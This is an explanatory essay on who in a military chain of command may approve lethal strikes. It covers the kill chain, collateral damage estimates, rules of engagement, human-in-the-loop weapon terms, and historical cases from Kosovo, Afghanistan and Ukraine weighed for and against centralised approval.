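# Who should approve a lethal strike: levels of command, delay and human control of weapons

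## How an attack is approved, and who may approve it

A soldier, pilot or drone operator who can see an enemy target does not always have the power to attack it. In most modern armed forces, a specific person must hold that power, which US forces call target engagement authority. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Air-Ground Task Force Fires and Effects* (2024) uses the term for a person whom a command designates to approve attacks, and who may be able to delegate that power to subordinates. Depending on the war, the target and the weapon, the person who approves an attack may be a head of government, a general in a distant headquarters, or a sergeant in the field.

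Armed forces have long disagreed about which level of command should approve attacks. Senior commanders can bring more lawyers, intelligence and political judgement to each decision, but delegating approval can let forces act sooner and rely on people closer to the scene.

The dispute covers cyber attacks and jamming as well as bombs and shells. *Fire for Effect* (Berwanger, 2019) gives the US joint definition of "fires" as the use of weapon systems or other actions to create lethal or nonlethal effects on a target. This includes a cyber attack on a radar network or the jamming of a radio link. Soldiers commonly call fires kinetic when they work by impact or explosion, and non-kinetic when they work by cyber attack, jamming or influence. The word "kinetic" did not appear in US joint doctrine when Berwanger wrote, because the services and commands could not agree on what it meant.

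### The kill chain

US forces break an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) traces the sequence to the late 1990s, when General John Jumper of the US Air Force wanted aircraft to strike newly spotted targets in under ten minutes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) has the fullest account of the steps, and the Marine Corps kept all six in its 2024 manual.

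Finding means that a sensor or an observer detects a possible target. To fix it, analysts establish where it is and what it is, which soldiers call positive identification. Someone then tracks it so that nobody loses it while the staff work. In the fourth step, target, the staff check the proposed attack against the law of war and the rules of engagement, choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians, and make sure that friendly forces are out of the way. They put an option to whoever holds engagement authority, who decides whether to approve it. Engaging means passing the order to the gun, ship or aircraft and carrying it out. Assessing means determining what the weapon did and whether to fire again.

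Identification comes two steps before approval, so the approver usually relies on an identification that other people made. However, the Joint Chiefs also want the force to keep checking what the object is until the weapon arrives.

Staffs can run several of the steps at once, and a single aircraft with both sensors and weapons may complete the first five with much less coordination. Benitez argued that approval should not count as a step at all, because who grants it depends on the rules of engagement and not on the mechanics of the attack. He has a point, since approval can come days before anyone finds the target on the ground, and with some missiles it can come after launch.

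In deliberate targeting, a force plans attacks in advance on targets it already knows about, and approval days ahead is normal. The joint force commander approves, rejects or amends a ranked list of these targets. Staffs then schedule each target for a set time or keep it on call. Dynamic targeting covers targets that appear or become important too late for that plan, usually within the current 24 hours. Planned targets still go through the six steps on the day of the attack, but for them the steps mostly confirm a decision that a commander has already made.

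Developing a target may take weeks to months in a joint headquarters but minutes to hours in a tactical unit, according to the U.S. Army's targeting manual, *FM 3-60* (2023). Putting a target on a list does not authorize an attack on it. The U.S. Marine Corps separates the authority to validate a target (confirm that it meets the commander's criteria and legal requirements) from the authority to engage it, and an officer may hold one without the other.

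### Levels of command

An echelon is a level of command. The size of each echelon varies a good deal between armies and wars, and the figures here are only approximate for the US Army.

| Echelon | Rough size | Usual commander |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 100–200 | Captain |
| Battalion | 500–1,000 | Lieutenant colonel |
| Brigade | 3,000–5,000 | Colonel |
| Division | 10,000–20,000 | Major general |
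| Corps | 20,000–50,000 or more | Lieutenant general |
| Theatre or combatant command | All forces in a region | General or admiral |
| National government | All forces | Defence minister, head of government |

In the American system, engagement authority typically starts with a combatant commander, the four-star officer responsible for a region such as the Middle East, who answers to the secretary of defense and the president. Under the Marine Corps manual, it can pass to the commander of a joint task force, then to the heads of the air, land or sea components, and then to tactical control posts, commanders on the scene and individuals such as the controller on the ground who clears an aircraft to drop a bomb.

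In armed conflict, commanders typically delegate the authority to approve an attack to the lowest practical level, but certain sensitive targets may need a decision from above the combatant command. Commanders may also keep authority at higher levels during the opening and closing phases of an operation and delegate more of it in between. Many information activities also need the agreement of other government agencies, which adds time.

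Whoever is given the authority to approve a strike also takes on the work of identifying the target, fixing its exact coordinates, choosing the weapon, estimating civilian harm and controlling the airspace. This work limits how far down the chain of command the authority can practically be delegated. The U.S. Army concedes that its units typically lack the people and equipment to develop targets to the joint standard, so a brigade commander with the power to approve a strike may still depend on a higher headquarters for the analysis behind it.

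### Law, safety and authority

Approving an attack involves three questions, which different people answer from different evidence: whether the target is lawful and is what the force thinks it is, whether the attack will endanger friendly troops or aircraft, and whether the person giving the order has the power to give it. Arguments about "approval" often confuse these questions, but an attack must pass all three tests. An enemy tank may be a lawful target while a friendly patrol is walking past it. A battalion commander may be right about both the tank and the patrol and still lack the authority to fire a rocket that the division commander has reserved.

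The law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to take feasible precautions. It also forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Commanders apply some of these rules through lists. A no-strike list names protected places and things. A restricted target list names valid targets that forces may strike only under certain conditions, such as only at night or only with a particular weapon.

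Clearance of fires is the process of checking that a strike will not endanger friendly forces. Alexei Hoffman, a former US Army forward observer, described the usual sequence for artillery in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute. The observer sees the target and sends a request. A fire support officer compares the request with the plan of manoeuvre. An airspace element confirms that nothing is flying between the gun and the target. Then a commander, or someone with delegated authority, approves the mission and the guns fire. Most of the sequence is a search for friendly soldiers and aircraft, though people easily mistake all of it for a request for permission because it ends with the commander's approval.

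Different people did these jobs because no one soldier had all the information, but that is changing. In Ukraine in 2023, Hoffman watched two soldiers complete the sequence in ninety seconds, including the checks, which one of them made in his head. One soldier flew the drone while the other followed its video on one screen and friendly positions on a second.

### Collateral damage estimates

A collateral damage estimate is a forecast of the harm an attack may do to civilians and civilian objects. The method in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) has five levels. Analysts start with an initial assessment of the target's surroundings, refine it weapon by weapon, and at the fifth level estimate how many people the attack may kill or injure. The method draws on weapons tests, observations from combat and computer models. The Joint Chiefs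 warned commanders not to mistake the result for fact, and not to use the method as the sole reason for not attacking a lawful target. CICDE (2014), from France's joint doctrine centre, likewise presents its own method as an aid to decision and not as a set of restrictions.

The casualty estimate affects who may approve the attack. Under the 2015 instruction, the president or the secretary of defense sets the thresholds for an operation, and combatant commanders may set their own if neither does. If the estimate exceeded a fixed number, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the target became "sensitive" and went to a higher level of command for special review.

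Defense Daily reported that the Pentagon removed cut-off values such as this one from its doctrine in 2018. The Pentagon told the publication that dropping them was a lesson of the war against Islamic State. It has classified the successor instruction, so outsiders cannot readily check what thresholds apply today.

The power to approve strikes can also shift during a war. US forces in Iraq and Syria used a sliding scale of allowable civilian casualties, and in late 2015 the Pentagon moved approval of the riskier strikes from US Central Command to Sean MacFarland, the general running the war, according to Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016).

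### Rules of engagement and self-defence

Rules of engagement are orders that state when, against whom and with what force troops may act. According to Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's War with the Rules of Engagement*, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs signs the American standing rules. The theatre commander adapts them to a particular war, and each commander below adapts them again, through as many as nine levels. Soldiers may receive the result as a pocket-sized card. A subordinate may generally tighten the rules but needs permission to loosen them.

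Commanders often withhold or release powers through what the standing rules call supplemental measures. A senior commander reserves a type of weapon or a tactic, and a subordinate who needs it asks for permission to use it. The measures can loosen or tighten the rules, and the Marine Corps notes that commanders often use them to tighten the rules.

The rules can also designate an enemy force as hostile. Troops may then attack its identified members even if they have done nothing threatening. In a large conventional war, a tank crew facing an enemy tank doesn't need to ask for approval before firing. Who approves an attack matters most for artillery, aircraft, drones, missiles and cyber attack, and wherever civilians are close by.

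American unit commanders need no engagement authority from above to act in self-defence, unlike in a planned attack. They have both a right and an obligation to respond to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. The Joint Chiefs' instruction on collateral damage expressly preserves that right, including for troops in contact with the enemy, but the response should not exceed what is needed to deal decisively with the threat. Hostile intent is difficult to apply as a standard because someone has to judge it, often in seconds. A unit that interprets it broadly can treat as self-defence an attack that would otherwise have needed approval.

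Air defence crews may also have only seconds to decide, too little time to ask about each aircraft, so their commander sets a weapons control status in advance. Under "weapons hold", a crew fires only in self-defence or on a formal order. Under "weapons tight", it may fire at aircraft it has identified as hostile, but not at unidentified ones. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly, including aircraft it cannot identify.

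### NATO and the national veto

NATO forces use much the same steps and estimates, but governments share authority with commanders. The North Atlantic Council, which represents every member state and decides by consensus, authorises the rules of engagement for an alliance operation. Under *AJP-3.9* (2016), NATO's targeting doctrine, the no-strike list may include both places that the law protects and places that the Council has chosen to spare for policy reasons, so an attack on a listed building can breach policy without breaking the law.

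NATO members do not fully agree on what they are approving. In Edition B of NATO's *AJP-3.9*, the United States reserved the right to follow its own doctrine in alliance targeting because NATO's definition of a target includes people's attitudes and behaviour, and the American definition is narrower. In a reservation to the 2016 edition, Italy accepted positive identification as late as the execution phase only for dynamic targets.

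Each government also keeps final authority over its own forces. In a coalition air headquarters, an officer from each contributing country, called the red card holder, can refuse a mission on that country's behalf if it would breach national law or policy. The commander can often send another country's aircraft instead. In the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, however, allied governments reviewed some targets themselves, and France objected to several. A NATO commander may formally hold engagement authority and still need a national government's consent.

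### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers have a separate set of terms for a person's role once a weapon is running. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves the target. With a human on the loop, it selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets by itself and nobody can intervene.

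A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or types of target, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, with or without a supervisor. US policy on autonomous weapons makes the same distinction.

Benitez sketched two ways approval might work for missiles that search for their own targets. In the first, the missile finds a possible target, sends back its evidence and waits for approval. In the second, someone approves the attack before launch and the missile completes it alone. That person has approved a description of a target rather than a particular truck. A commander who orders "weapons free" gives a human gunner a similar kind of approval.

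Software can also prepare the decision while people carry out the attack. In Project Shrike, a US Army system that Hoffman describes for the Modern War Institute, a drone feed identifies the target, the software writes the request for artillery, and a soldier accepts or rejects the request on a screen. This counts as having a human in the loop even if the soldier knows little about the target.

### An invented example

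In this invented example, a brigade's armed drone spots a pickup truck with a heavy machine gun beside a row of houses. Under the theatre commander's rules, the brigade commander can approve a strike if the staff expect no civilian casualties, but only the theatre commander can approve one that might kill a civilian. Real orders divide this authority differently.

Suppose the truck is firing on an infantry platoon. The platoon leader can order return fire at once. If the platoon asks for help from the drone or from artillery, someone must still check that no friendly troops or aircraft are in the way, but the request does not have to go to the theatre commander. The law of war applies in self-defence too, so the risk to the houses still matters. An officer who could stop the gun with a small missile would struggle to justify flattening the street. If the truck breaks off and no longer threatens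 anyone, self-defence no longer justifies an attack, and the platoon needs approval from someone with engagement authority.

Now suppose the truck has not fired, will be gone in a few minutes, and stands beside houses that are empty as far as anyone can tell. Striking it would be dynamic targeting. Analysts confirm that the truck belongs to the enemy, and the staff estimate that there will be no civilian casualties and clear the airspace. The brigade commander then approves the strike, or a watch officer does if the commander has delegated the power. If the theatre commander had reserved approval of all drone strikes, the brigade would have to send the request up the chain of command, and the truck might leave before the answer came.

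Finally, suppose families are at home and the estimate is that the strike may kill several people. The brigade commander cannot approve it, so the request goes to the theatre commander or, if the rules class the target as sensitive, to the secretary of defense or the president.

Meanwhile, the staff can change their request. Each casualty estimate applies to a specific weapon and aim point, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff list several ways to lower it, such as using a fuse that lets the warhead bury itself before it explodes, or choosing an aim point further from the houses. The drone can also wait until the truck drives away from the houses. If any of these changes cuts the expected civilian casualties to zero, the decision returns to the brigade commander. If none does, and the expected deaths are excessive for the sake of one truck, the attack is unlawful and no commander at any level may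 order it.

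## The case for keeping approval at high levels

In the invented example, the brigade commander could no longer decide once families were at home, because the theatre commander had reserved such decisions. Many officers resent such arrangements, but defenders argue that whoever can see the target often doesn't know what else depends on it.

### What one strike can cost

During the Kosovo war of 1999, an American B-2 bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It hit the building it was aiming for, but intelligence officials looking for a Yugoslav arms agency had picked out the wrong building on overhead images, and their map did not show that the embassy had moved in 1996. *Command in Air War* (Kometer, 2005) reports that the strike was followed by a crisis between Washington and Beijing, strain within NATO, disrupted peace negotiations and a two-week halt to the bombing of Belgrade.

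A head of government can weigh consequences like these, which a bomber crew cannot, and will also have to answer for them. But the embassy strike is weak support for high-level approval, because NATO required approval at several levels for every fixed target in that war, presumably including this one. The approvers relied on the same mistaken identification as everyone else, so they could judge the political risk of hitting an arms agency but not that of hitting an embassy.

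A better example is Bosnia in 1995, where Lieutenant General Michael Ryan, who commanded NATO's air strikes, personally chose every aim point and weapon. He feared that one serious incident of civilian deaths would end political support for the campaign. Kometer thinks Ryan was probably more cautious on this point than the American diplomats whose negotiations the bombing helped.

At first in Kosovo, experienced pilots who found targets and directed other aircraft onto them could approve attacks themselves. On 14 April 1999, one of these pilots mistook a column of civilian vehicles near Djakovica for a military convoy and directed an attack on it. After this and other incidents, the air operations centre took the power back. In Kometer's account, it did so because NATO was trying to outlast the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, and a split in the alliance over civilian deaths would have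 hurt that effort far more than any single attack could help it. In the last two weeks of the war, a rebel offensive forced Serb troops into the open. Attacks could now achieve much more, and commanders let the pilots approve them again within a set area.

Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, described a related trade-off for nuclear weapons in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Governments want these weapons always to work when a legitimate leader orders their use, and never to go off otherwise. Under what Feaver called assertive control, civilian leaders control the weapons tightly, which helps prevent accidental or unauthorized use. Under delegative control, officers have more freedom to use them, which helps ensure the weapons can still be used if an enemy kills the leaders or cuts them off. The stakes of an air strike are far lower, but a commander who reserves approval makes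 the same kind of trade-off, accepting some missed targets to prevent some wrong attacks. Autocrats may also have a motive that has little to do with the quality of the strikes. Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* notes that they sometimes control subordinates tightly to prevent a coup.

### What headquarters know and what they share out

On 11 May 1999, a control aircraft shocked two American A-10 pilots over Kosovo by telling them to bomb a permanent building, which the rules of engagement then forbade. It later told them to bomb the building again because there were soldiers in and around it, then sent them to a nearby barn that held armoured vehicles. The pilots complied warily. They learned only afterwards that the directions were based on a Predator drone's video and had come through the air operations centre. Such video could also stop an attack. *Reach-Forward*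 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2002) describes a case in which it showed a farm tractor close to a Serb armoured vehicle, and the centre refused permission to strike.

A headquarters may well have intelligence that the unit lacks, but in Kosovo this was unusual. For most targets the staff had only the pilot's description over the radio, so the person deciding knew less than the pilot. Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, call situational understanding the rarest command characteristic. They complain that American doctrine starts with a bias towards delegation but gives officers no tools for deciding where control should sit. If they are right, neither high rank nor closeness to the target settles who should decide.

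Aircraft and missiles are also scarce, so someone has to allocate them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the air commander kept F-16s in the air to destroy air defences as staff found them. Pilots who had circled for hours without orders began radioing around for anyone who needed a target bombed. Ground troops were delighted, and Kometer thinks the pilots may have helped the advance on Baghdad. But he points out that the air commander needed those F-16s to protect other aircraft and hit urgent targets, and was liable to lose track of what they had bombed.

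Lythgoe (2020), in *Beyond Auftragstaktik*, uses two Israeli wars to make the argument about coordination. In 1956 Israeli brigades fought almost independently, failed to support one another, and often fired on their own side. Israeli commanders tightened control before the 1967 war and did far better. The two wars differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of command, and Lythgoe is writing about brigades on the move, not the approval of single strikes. He also thinks US Army commanders often overcontrol because they distrust their subordinates or fear risk. Still, the friendly fire of 1956 illustrates what can happen when nobody above the brigades is coordinating them.

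A single approver can also apply the same standard to every strike, while brigade commanders may each apply a different one. But written rules can provide much of the same consistency. In Iraq in 2003, General Tommy Franks, the American commander, used a table that specified who could approve each class of target and how much verification it needed.

Finally, an approver who is not under fire or short of fuel may judge more calmly. *Tactical Generals* (Singer, 2009) describes a four-star general who spent two hours watching drone video of a compound where two insurgent leaders were hiding. He concluded that it was a legitimate target and ordered the strike only after seeing armed men come and go. He also chose the size of the bomb. But distant approvers face pressures of their own. Once pilots in Kosovo began referring most targets upwards, the staff seem to have become more cautious because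 they were now directly responsible for the result.

Lamb (2020), in *The Micromanagement Myth and Mission Command*, makes the broadest case for senior involvement. He reviewed American operations since the Second World War and concluded that too little civilian oversight had done far more harm than too much. He argues that commentators wrongly treated the US intervention in Somalia as a warning against meddling, when it was a failure of oversight. This supports high-level strike approval only indirectly, since a president can oversee a war closely without approving any individual strikes.

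Lamb offers a more useful rule here, which is that senior leaders should override a subordinate only when their broader view shows them a danger to the larger enterprise, not when their past experience makes them want to do the job differently. By that test, Singer's general had good grounds for deciding whether to attack the compound, but weaker grounds for choosing the bomb.

### Remote approval in Afghanistan in 2001

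During the war in Afghanistan, US commanders had their first long experience of approving single strikes from another continent. Franks, who then led US Central Command, stayed mostly at his headquarters in Tampa, Florida, while his air commander worked from an operations centre in Saudi Arabia. Both received live drone video by satellite, and Franks or his senior staff often decided whether to approve a particular strike. In the Gulf War ten years earlier, the theatre commander had not watched air strikes in real time or approved lists of targets once the fighting began.

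The restrictions began in Washington. President George W. Bush's advisers wanted to avoid any impression of a war against Afghans or Islam, so they required the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, to clear all "sensitive" targets, including roads, electrical power and industry. He also had to approve strikes likely to cause moderate or high collateral damage. Rumsfeld later passed the authority to Franks, who passed it to his staff in Florida. It went no further. Kometer suspects the first decision had led each level to assume that someone senior had to hold the power.

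According to Kometer, on the second night of the war a CIA drone found a convoy near Kandahar thought to be carrying Mullah Omar, the Taliban leader. Franks watched the video in Florida. In his memoirs he says he asked the operations centre to arrange an air attack while the convoy was still in the open, but the centre was too slow. Brigadier General David Deptula, who directed the centre, recalls instead that he had F-18s twenty miles away and that the air commander was trying to reach Franks for permission to use them. Deptula then saw a vehicle on the screen explode without warning, because Franks had ordered the drone to fire.

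The survivors drove off to another building. CIA analysts, also watching, told Franks it was a mosque, but he disagreed and telephoned Rumsfeld for permission to bomb it. Press reports at the time said the vehicles had scattered and Omar had gone before approval for a strike arrived.

Kometer could not reconcile the two accounts, and concluded that nobody involved had the whole picture. Only commanders in Florida could authorise the attack, but commanders in Saudi Arabia directly controlled the aircraft. Keeping the decision at the top had left no one in full control of the attack, even though centralisation is meant to provide that control.

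The colonel who ran the cell for urgent targets at the centre in Saudi Arabia said that getting permission from Florida was his team's biggest hurdle. Franks conceded that his forces may have watched one convoy near Kandahar for three and a half hours before striking it. He explained that aid convoys used the same roads and that someone had to establish whose vehicles these were. That is a valid reason for waiting, and officers closer to the scene would also have had to identify the vehicles.

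Airmen concluded that headquarters had made them miss targets and should have let the air commander in the region decide. Air & Space Forces Magazine said the damage was easy to measure in missed strikes, but gave no count of them. It also said the arrangement had been bearable because the Taliban had no sophisticated air defences and the air campaign was small. There were rarely more than a dozen aircraft over Afghanistan at once in the first three months. In the Gulf War, by contrast, the coalition often hit more than 1,000 aim points in a day, and a staff in Florida could not have dealt with that many requests for approval.

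Franks thought the new communications had let him give guidance without doing his subordinates' work. He also kept control because only his headquarters was in touch with everybody. The United States at first had no conventional ground headquarters in Afghanistan, and CIA drones came under military direction only at his level. By 2003, in Iraq, he had a fuller command structure and a rehearsed team, and he delegated far more. For some attacks on Scud missile launchers, even the crew of a radar aircraft could give the order.

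### Washington and the shared screen

Outside active war zones, a strike is also an act of foreign policy, and presidents have often kept close control of the decision. A policy that Joe Biden signed in October 2022 required the president to approve each addition to the list of suspected terrorists whom US forces could target there. It also required near certainty that an attack would not harm civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Admin Loosens Rules for US Military Airstrikes* (2025) reports that some high-profile strikes under Biden needed approval from senior White House and Pentagon officials, and that the Trump administration relaxed this requirement in early 2025.

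Brigadier General John Cogbill, who oversaw fires at Central Command, said that a decision in Washington by the Joint Staff, the defence secretary or the president could take days or weeks. His staff might have to print secret material in secure rooms and send a briefing slide supported by more than a hundred top-secret photographs and other intelligence. By the time the secretary saw the slide, the target might have changed.

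Defense One's *CENTCOM Exercise Aims To Speed Up the Pace of War* describes an attempt to fix this. In an exercise called Scarlet Dragon Oasis, Central Command set out to pass an analyst's targeting data digitally up to the defence secretary, so that the analyst, the regional commander and the secretary would all see the same live information in a web browser. If civilians walked up to a communications site after analysts had marked it as a target, the person approving the strike would see them. Software handled chores such as copying data and checking that the right people had received it, but did not search the video for targets.

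If this works, it weakens a common objection to high-level approval, which is that senior officials decide late and on stale evidence. It would also give more people a chance to notice that something about the target was wrong. However, the organisers were describing their hopes, and Defense One reports no comparison of approval times with and without the system. A shared screen will also not remove the obstacles that Central Command's technology chief, Schuyler Moore, attributed to policy or to people who did not understand each other's procedures.

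Better communications may encourage senior leaders to take decisions they would otherwise have left alone. Defense One (2017) argued that every improvement in information technology has brought more centralised control, and noted that Prussian generals complained about constant telegrams from headquarters in the nineteenth century. During the American attempt to rescue the cargo ship Mayaguez in 1975, the commander on the scene received so much advice from Washington that he switched off his radios. Marine Corps Association's *Decentralized Decision Making* blames the same habit in today's officers on two decades of war with uninterrupted communications and constant drone video. The habit could be very dangerous against an enemy that can locate transmitters. CEPA, a think tank, warns that radio and network traffic give away command posts more often than anything else does.

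### A narrow view and limited time

Singer says it makes perfect sense for a general who can see the fighting to want to shape it, since nobody knows the commander's intent better than the commander. But he complains that these "tactical generals" overestimate what they can see. During Operation Anaconda, a battle in eastern Afghanistan in March 2002, American commanders watching live video mistook al-Qaeda fighters crossing a mountain for Americans, because the plan had put Americans there. A year later in Iraq, Franks saw no enemy units near part of his force on a digital map and angrily concluded that his troops were idle. They were in one of the hardest fights of the invasion, against irregular bands too small to appear on the map.

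While Singer's four-star general watched one compound for two hours, nobody was doing the general's job, and the captains and majors whose work he had taken over could not do it for him. Singer also worries that the next generation of commanders will reach high rank without having made such decisions themselves. He recommends what he calls enlightened control, in which senior officers give just enough guidance and learn when to intervene and when to leave a decision alone. He does not rule out their approving strikes.

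General Stanley McChrystal, who led US special operations forces in Iraq, came to doubt the value of his own approvals. Subordinates woke him at night to authorise strikes, and unless he had been following the target himself, he usually knew only what the officer had just told him. He called his part "a rubber stamp that slowed the process". His account weakens the case for high-level approval because senior commanders' wider knowledge is supposed to justify it.

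In *Command in the Twenty-First Century*, the sociologist Anthony King treats McChrystal's experience as a sign of a broader change. He argues that armed forces have had different "command regimes", or settled ways of making decisions, and that Western forces are moving from one dominated by an individual commander to a more collective and professional one. He still regards commanders as indispensable. He also warns against generalising from McChrystal, whose evidence comes from a single, unusual organisation and who had every reason to present himself well. On King's account, the picture of one senior officer personally weighing each strike is out of date at any level of command.

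### Accidents between headquarters

When a distant headquarters joins an attack, people in several places split a job that one crew used to do alone. Kometer thinks this division can itself cause accidents, in which small failures combine in a way nobody foresaw.

In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people on board. The crew of a radar aircraft had tracked the helicopters earlier and was talking to the pilots, but did not warn them. The helicopters' radios were incompatible with the fighters', and the helicopter crews and fighter pilots had different versions of the day's orders. Over the years, each unit had adapted the written procedures to suit itself. So many people shared responsibility that everyone thought someone else was in charge. However, no distant general had approved the attack, and the pilots identified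 the helicopters hastily when they were in no danger and could have kept watching. Advocates of tighter control can therefore cite this case too.

Another example comes from Operation Anaconda, when the crew of an American gunship went to help after a helicopter under fire left a sailor behind on a mountain called Takur Ghar. The crew answered to one special operations headquarters while the mission belonged to another, and a discussion began over satellite radio about who was in charge. Controllers in a radar aircraft, apparently unaware of the rescue, kept trying to move the gunship away so that two B-52s could bomb a planned target. Then another headquarters, which the crew did not know, cleared them to fire on the landing zone. The crew refused because they could not tell friend from enemy on the ground and were not sure that this headquarters had the authority.

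## The case for giving approval to lower levels

Advocates of delegation often grant that a senior headquarters sees the political stakes better than a platoon does. Their complaint is about what happens while a request travels up the chain of command and the answer travels back. Put as an argument, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Many targets stay exposed for only a few minutes.
2. A capable enemy will jam or destroy the links between units and their headquarters.
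3. A large war produces more targets than a few senior officers can review.
4. The person watching a target knows things about it that do not travel up the chain.
5. Subordinates who never make these decisions do not learn to make them.

Therefore commanders should delegate approval to lower levels, and should do so before the fighting starts.

Each premise is a separate reason to delegate, so the conclusion could hold even if one or two were false. But a reason to delegate doesn't by itself show which level should give approval, and the premises differ a good deal in how far down the chain of command they support delegating it.

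### Mission command and the airpower rule

Advocates usually appeal to mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a task and leaves the method to subordinates. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, Mission Command* (2023) traces the approach to the nineteenth-century Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke, who wanted orders to contain only what subordinates could not work out for themselves. Prussian and German officers called it *Auftragstaktik*, or mission tactics. Kikuchi's *Mission Command in Networked Forces* (2025) states that the U.S. Army built it into its doctrine in the 1980s and the Marine Corps adopted it in its reforms after Vietnam. A subordinate typically needs to understand the intent of the commander two levels up in order to act sensibly when the orders no longer fit the situation or the radio fails.

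American airmen started from the opposite worry, that control was too divided. In February 1943 German forces beat American troops at the Kasserine Pass in Tunisia. One explanation at the time was that each air unit had answered to the ground commander it supported, which wasted the aircraft as a whole. By July, American doctrine was to put airpower under a single commander. Coleman's *Distributed Control* (2023) dates the slogan "centralized control, decentralized execution" to US Air Force doctrine of 1975. Under this rule the air commander sets priorities and assigns the aircraft, and the crews decide how to fly the mission.

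In 2009 Hinote, in *Centralized Control and Decentralized Execution*, warned that the rule named in the title was "in danger of becoming dogma". The Air Force replaced it in 2021 with "centralized command, distributed control, and decentralized execution". Coleman, an Air Force colonel, thinks the change is radical. The old rule did not cover what crews should do once they lost touch with the centre. Under the new one, a single commander keeps the authority, but several headquarters and control aircraft can direct forces on that commander's behalf. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force rewrites basic doctrine, focuses on mission command, airpower evolution* quotes General Charles Brown, then its chief of staff, telling leaders to "push decisions to the lowest competent, capable level".

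Neither tradition settles who should approve a strike, because both are mainly about how subordinates carry out a task their superiors have already set. Under Air Force doctrine, mission command gives nobody the power to make decisions outside the commander's legal authority. Many operational decisions stay with the joint force commander or the combatant commander unless one of them delegates the decision in an order. Mission command alone therefore does not give an officer the authority to approve attacks.

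### Targets that do not wait

The best evidence that targets vanish quickly comes from Ukraine, where the two armies watch each other constantly from the air. Alexei Hoffman reports in his Modern War Institute article that a vehicle that stops in the open or a gun that stays put after firing may come under attack before a request could have passed along the traditional chain of command.

The U.S. Air Force uses a case from Bosnia to show the harm that waiting can do. On 12 March 1994, Bosnian Serb artillery shelled French peacekeepers near the town of Bihac. Two NATO A-10s arrived within minutes of the request for help, and a gunship joined them later. But the UN secretary-general's special representative had to authorise the attack, and he spent several hours looking for a political solution involving the Bosnian Serb leader, Radovan Karadzic. Many French soldiers were injured during those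 hours. He approved the attack at midnight. Bad weather, poor communications and trouble finding the guns again then caused more delay, and the mission ended without an attack.

Bihac is a strong case against that particular arrangement, but a weaker one for giving approval to junior officers, because a NATO general could also have answered in minutes. The representative was also using the time to negotiate, unlike a staff officer with a backlog. And the French were already under fire, so the request was to defend troops in danger rather than to carry out a planned attack.

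A fleeting target generally needs someone who can approve the strike quickly, whatever their level of command. A general who is already watching the drone video can answer at once, as Franks did near Kandahar. A commander can also approve a type of target in advance, as an air defence commander does by ordering "weapons free". Many targets, such as bridges and factories, do not move, so speed matters less. The share of the delay that comes from approval, rather than from identifying the target or clearing the airspace, varies from strike to strike.

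### Links that fail

The claim about jamming is a forecast. Hostage and Broadwell (2014), in *Resilient Command and Control*, concede that nobody challenged American networks in Iraq, Afghanistan or Libya, but they call it preposterous to suppose that a sophisticated enemy would not want to disrupt them. Mulgund, in *Command and Control for Agile Combat Employment*, tells planners to treat poor contact with headquarters as normal. The Air Force now plans to scatter its aircraft over many small airfields to make them harder to destroy, which leaves more commanders dependent on long, fragile links to headquarters. Coleman adds that the Air Force's existing control centres and radar aircraft are scarce and vulnerable, and that some may not survive a war against a sophisticated enemy.

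Galey (2026), in *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment*, offers the fullest design for coping with this. He borrows a distinction from Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents in complex systems. In a tightly coupled system, each step depends on the one before with little slack, so a small failure can spread. In a loosely coupled system, the parts can carry on separately for a while. Galey wants armed forces to couple information tightly, so that everyone sees the same situation, and decisions loosely, so that nobody has to wait for permission. If an enemy then knocked out one headquarters, the others could still act.

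Galey's model is the Battle of Britain in 1940. Radar stations and ground observers reported German raids to filter rooms, which shared the same picture with all of Fighter Command. The sector stations decided when to launch fighters and where to send them, without waiting for approval from London. Galey anticipates the objection that defending one's own airspace is simpler than attacking, and points to the Normandy invasion of 1944. The Allies planned that air campaign centrally, but local air commanders switched fighter-bombers to new targets as the ground battle changed.

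These examples support delegation to fairly senior people with good information. They are weaker evidence of what happens when the information fails, which is a difficulty for Galey's design. The shared picture travels over the same networks as the requests for approval, and a yes or no takes up far less capacity than a live map, so a network that can carry the picture can usually carry the answer too. When the network cannot carry the picture, the subordinate decides on old information.

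Galey's solution is for commanders to build much of the shared understanding before the battle, by planning together and explaining what they want. This works better for conveying aims than facts that may change. A pilot can learn from a briefing which bridges the army needs intact, but not where a friendly patrol has moved since.

### Plans for lost contact

Hostage and Broadwell describe what should happen when a regional air commander loses contact with the network. If the break lasts minutes or hours, radar aircraft and lower control centres take over directing aircraft and follow the orders already issued for that day. If it lasts more than a day, they start on a series of orders prepared in advance. If it lasts for weeks, isolated units can combine into a larger force under a commander on the spot, who keeps trying to restore contact. Everyone knows beforehand how long to wait before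 each change.

This scheme delegates control, but Hostage and Broadwell insist that the air commander keeps all command authority. A unit that loses contact may therefore approve only the attacks it had been delegated authority to approve before the link broke.

In both of their examples, an imaginary officer leads a formation of F-35s. In the first, war has become inevitable, and she takes off with authority to begin combat. She knows the air commander's aims and the rules of engagement and needs no further order, so she could proceed even if her radio failed. In the second, the mission is politically sensitive and senior civilians have kept the decision to attack. She flies to her position and waits for a "go" call. If she doesn't receive one, even because her radio has failed, she does not attack, however the enemy forces are placed, though she may defend herself and other friendly forces.

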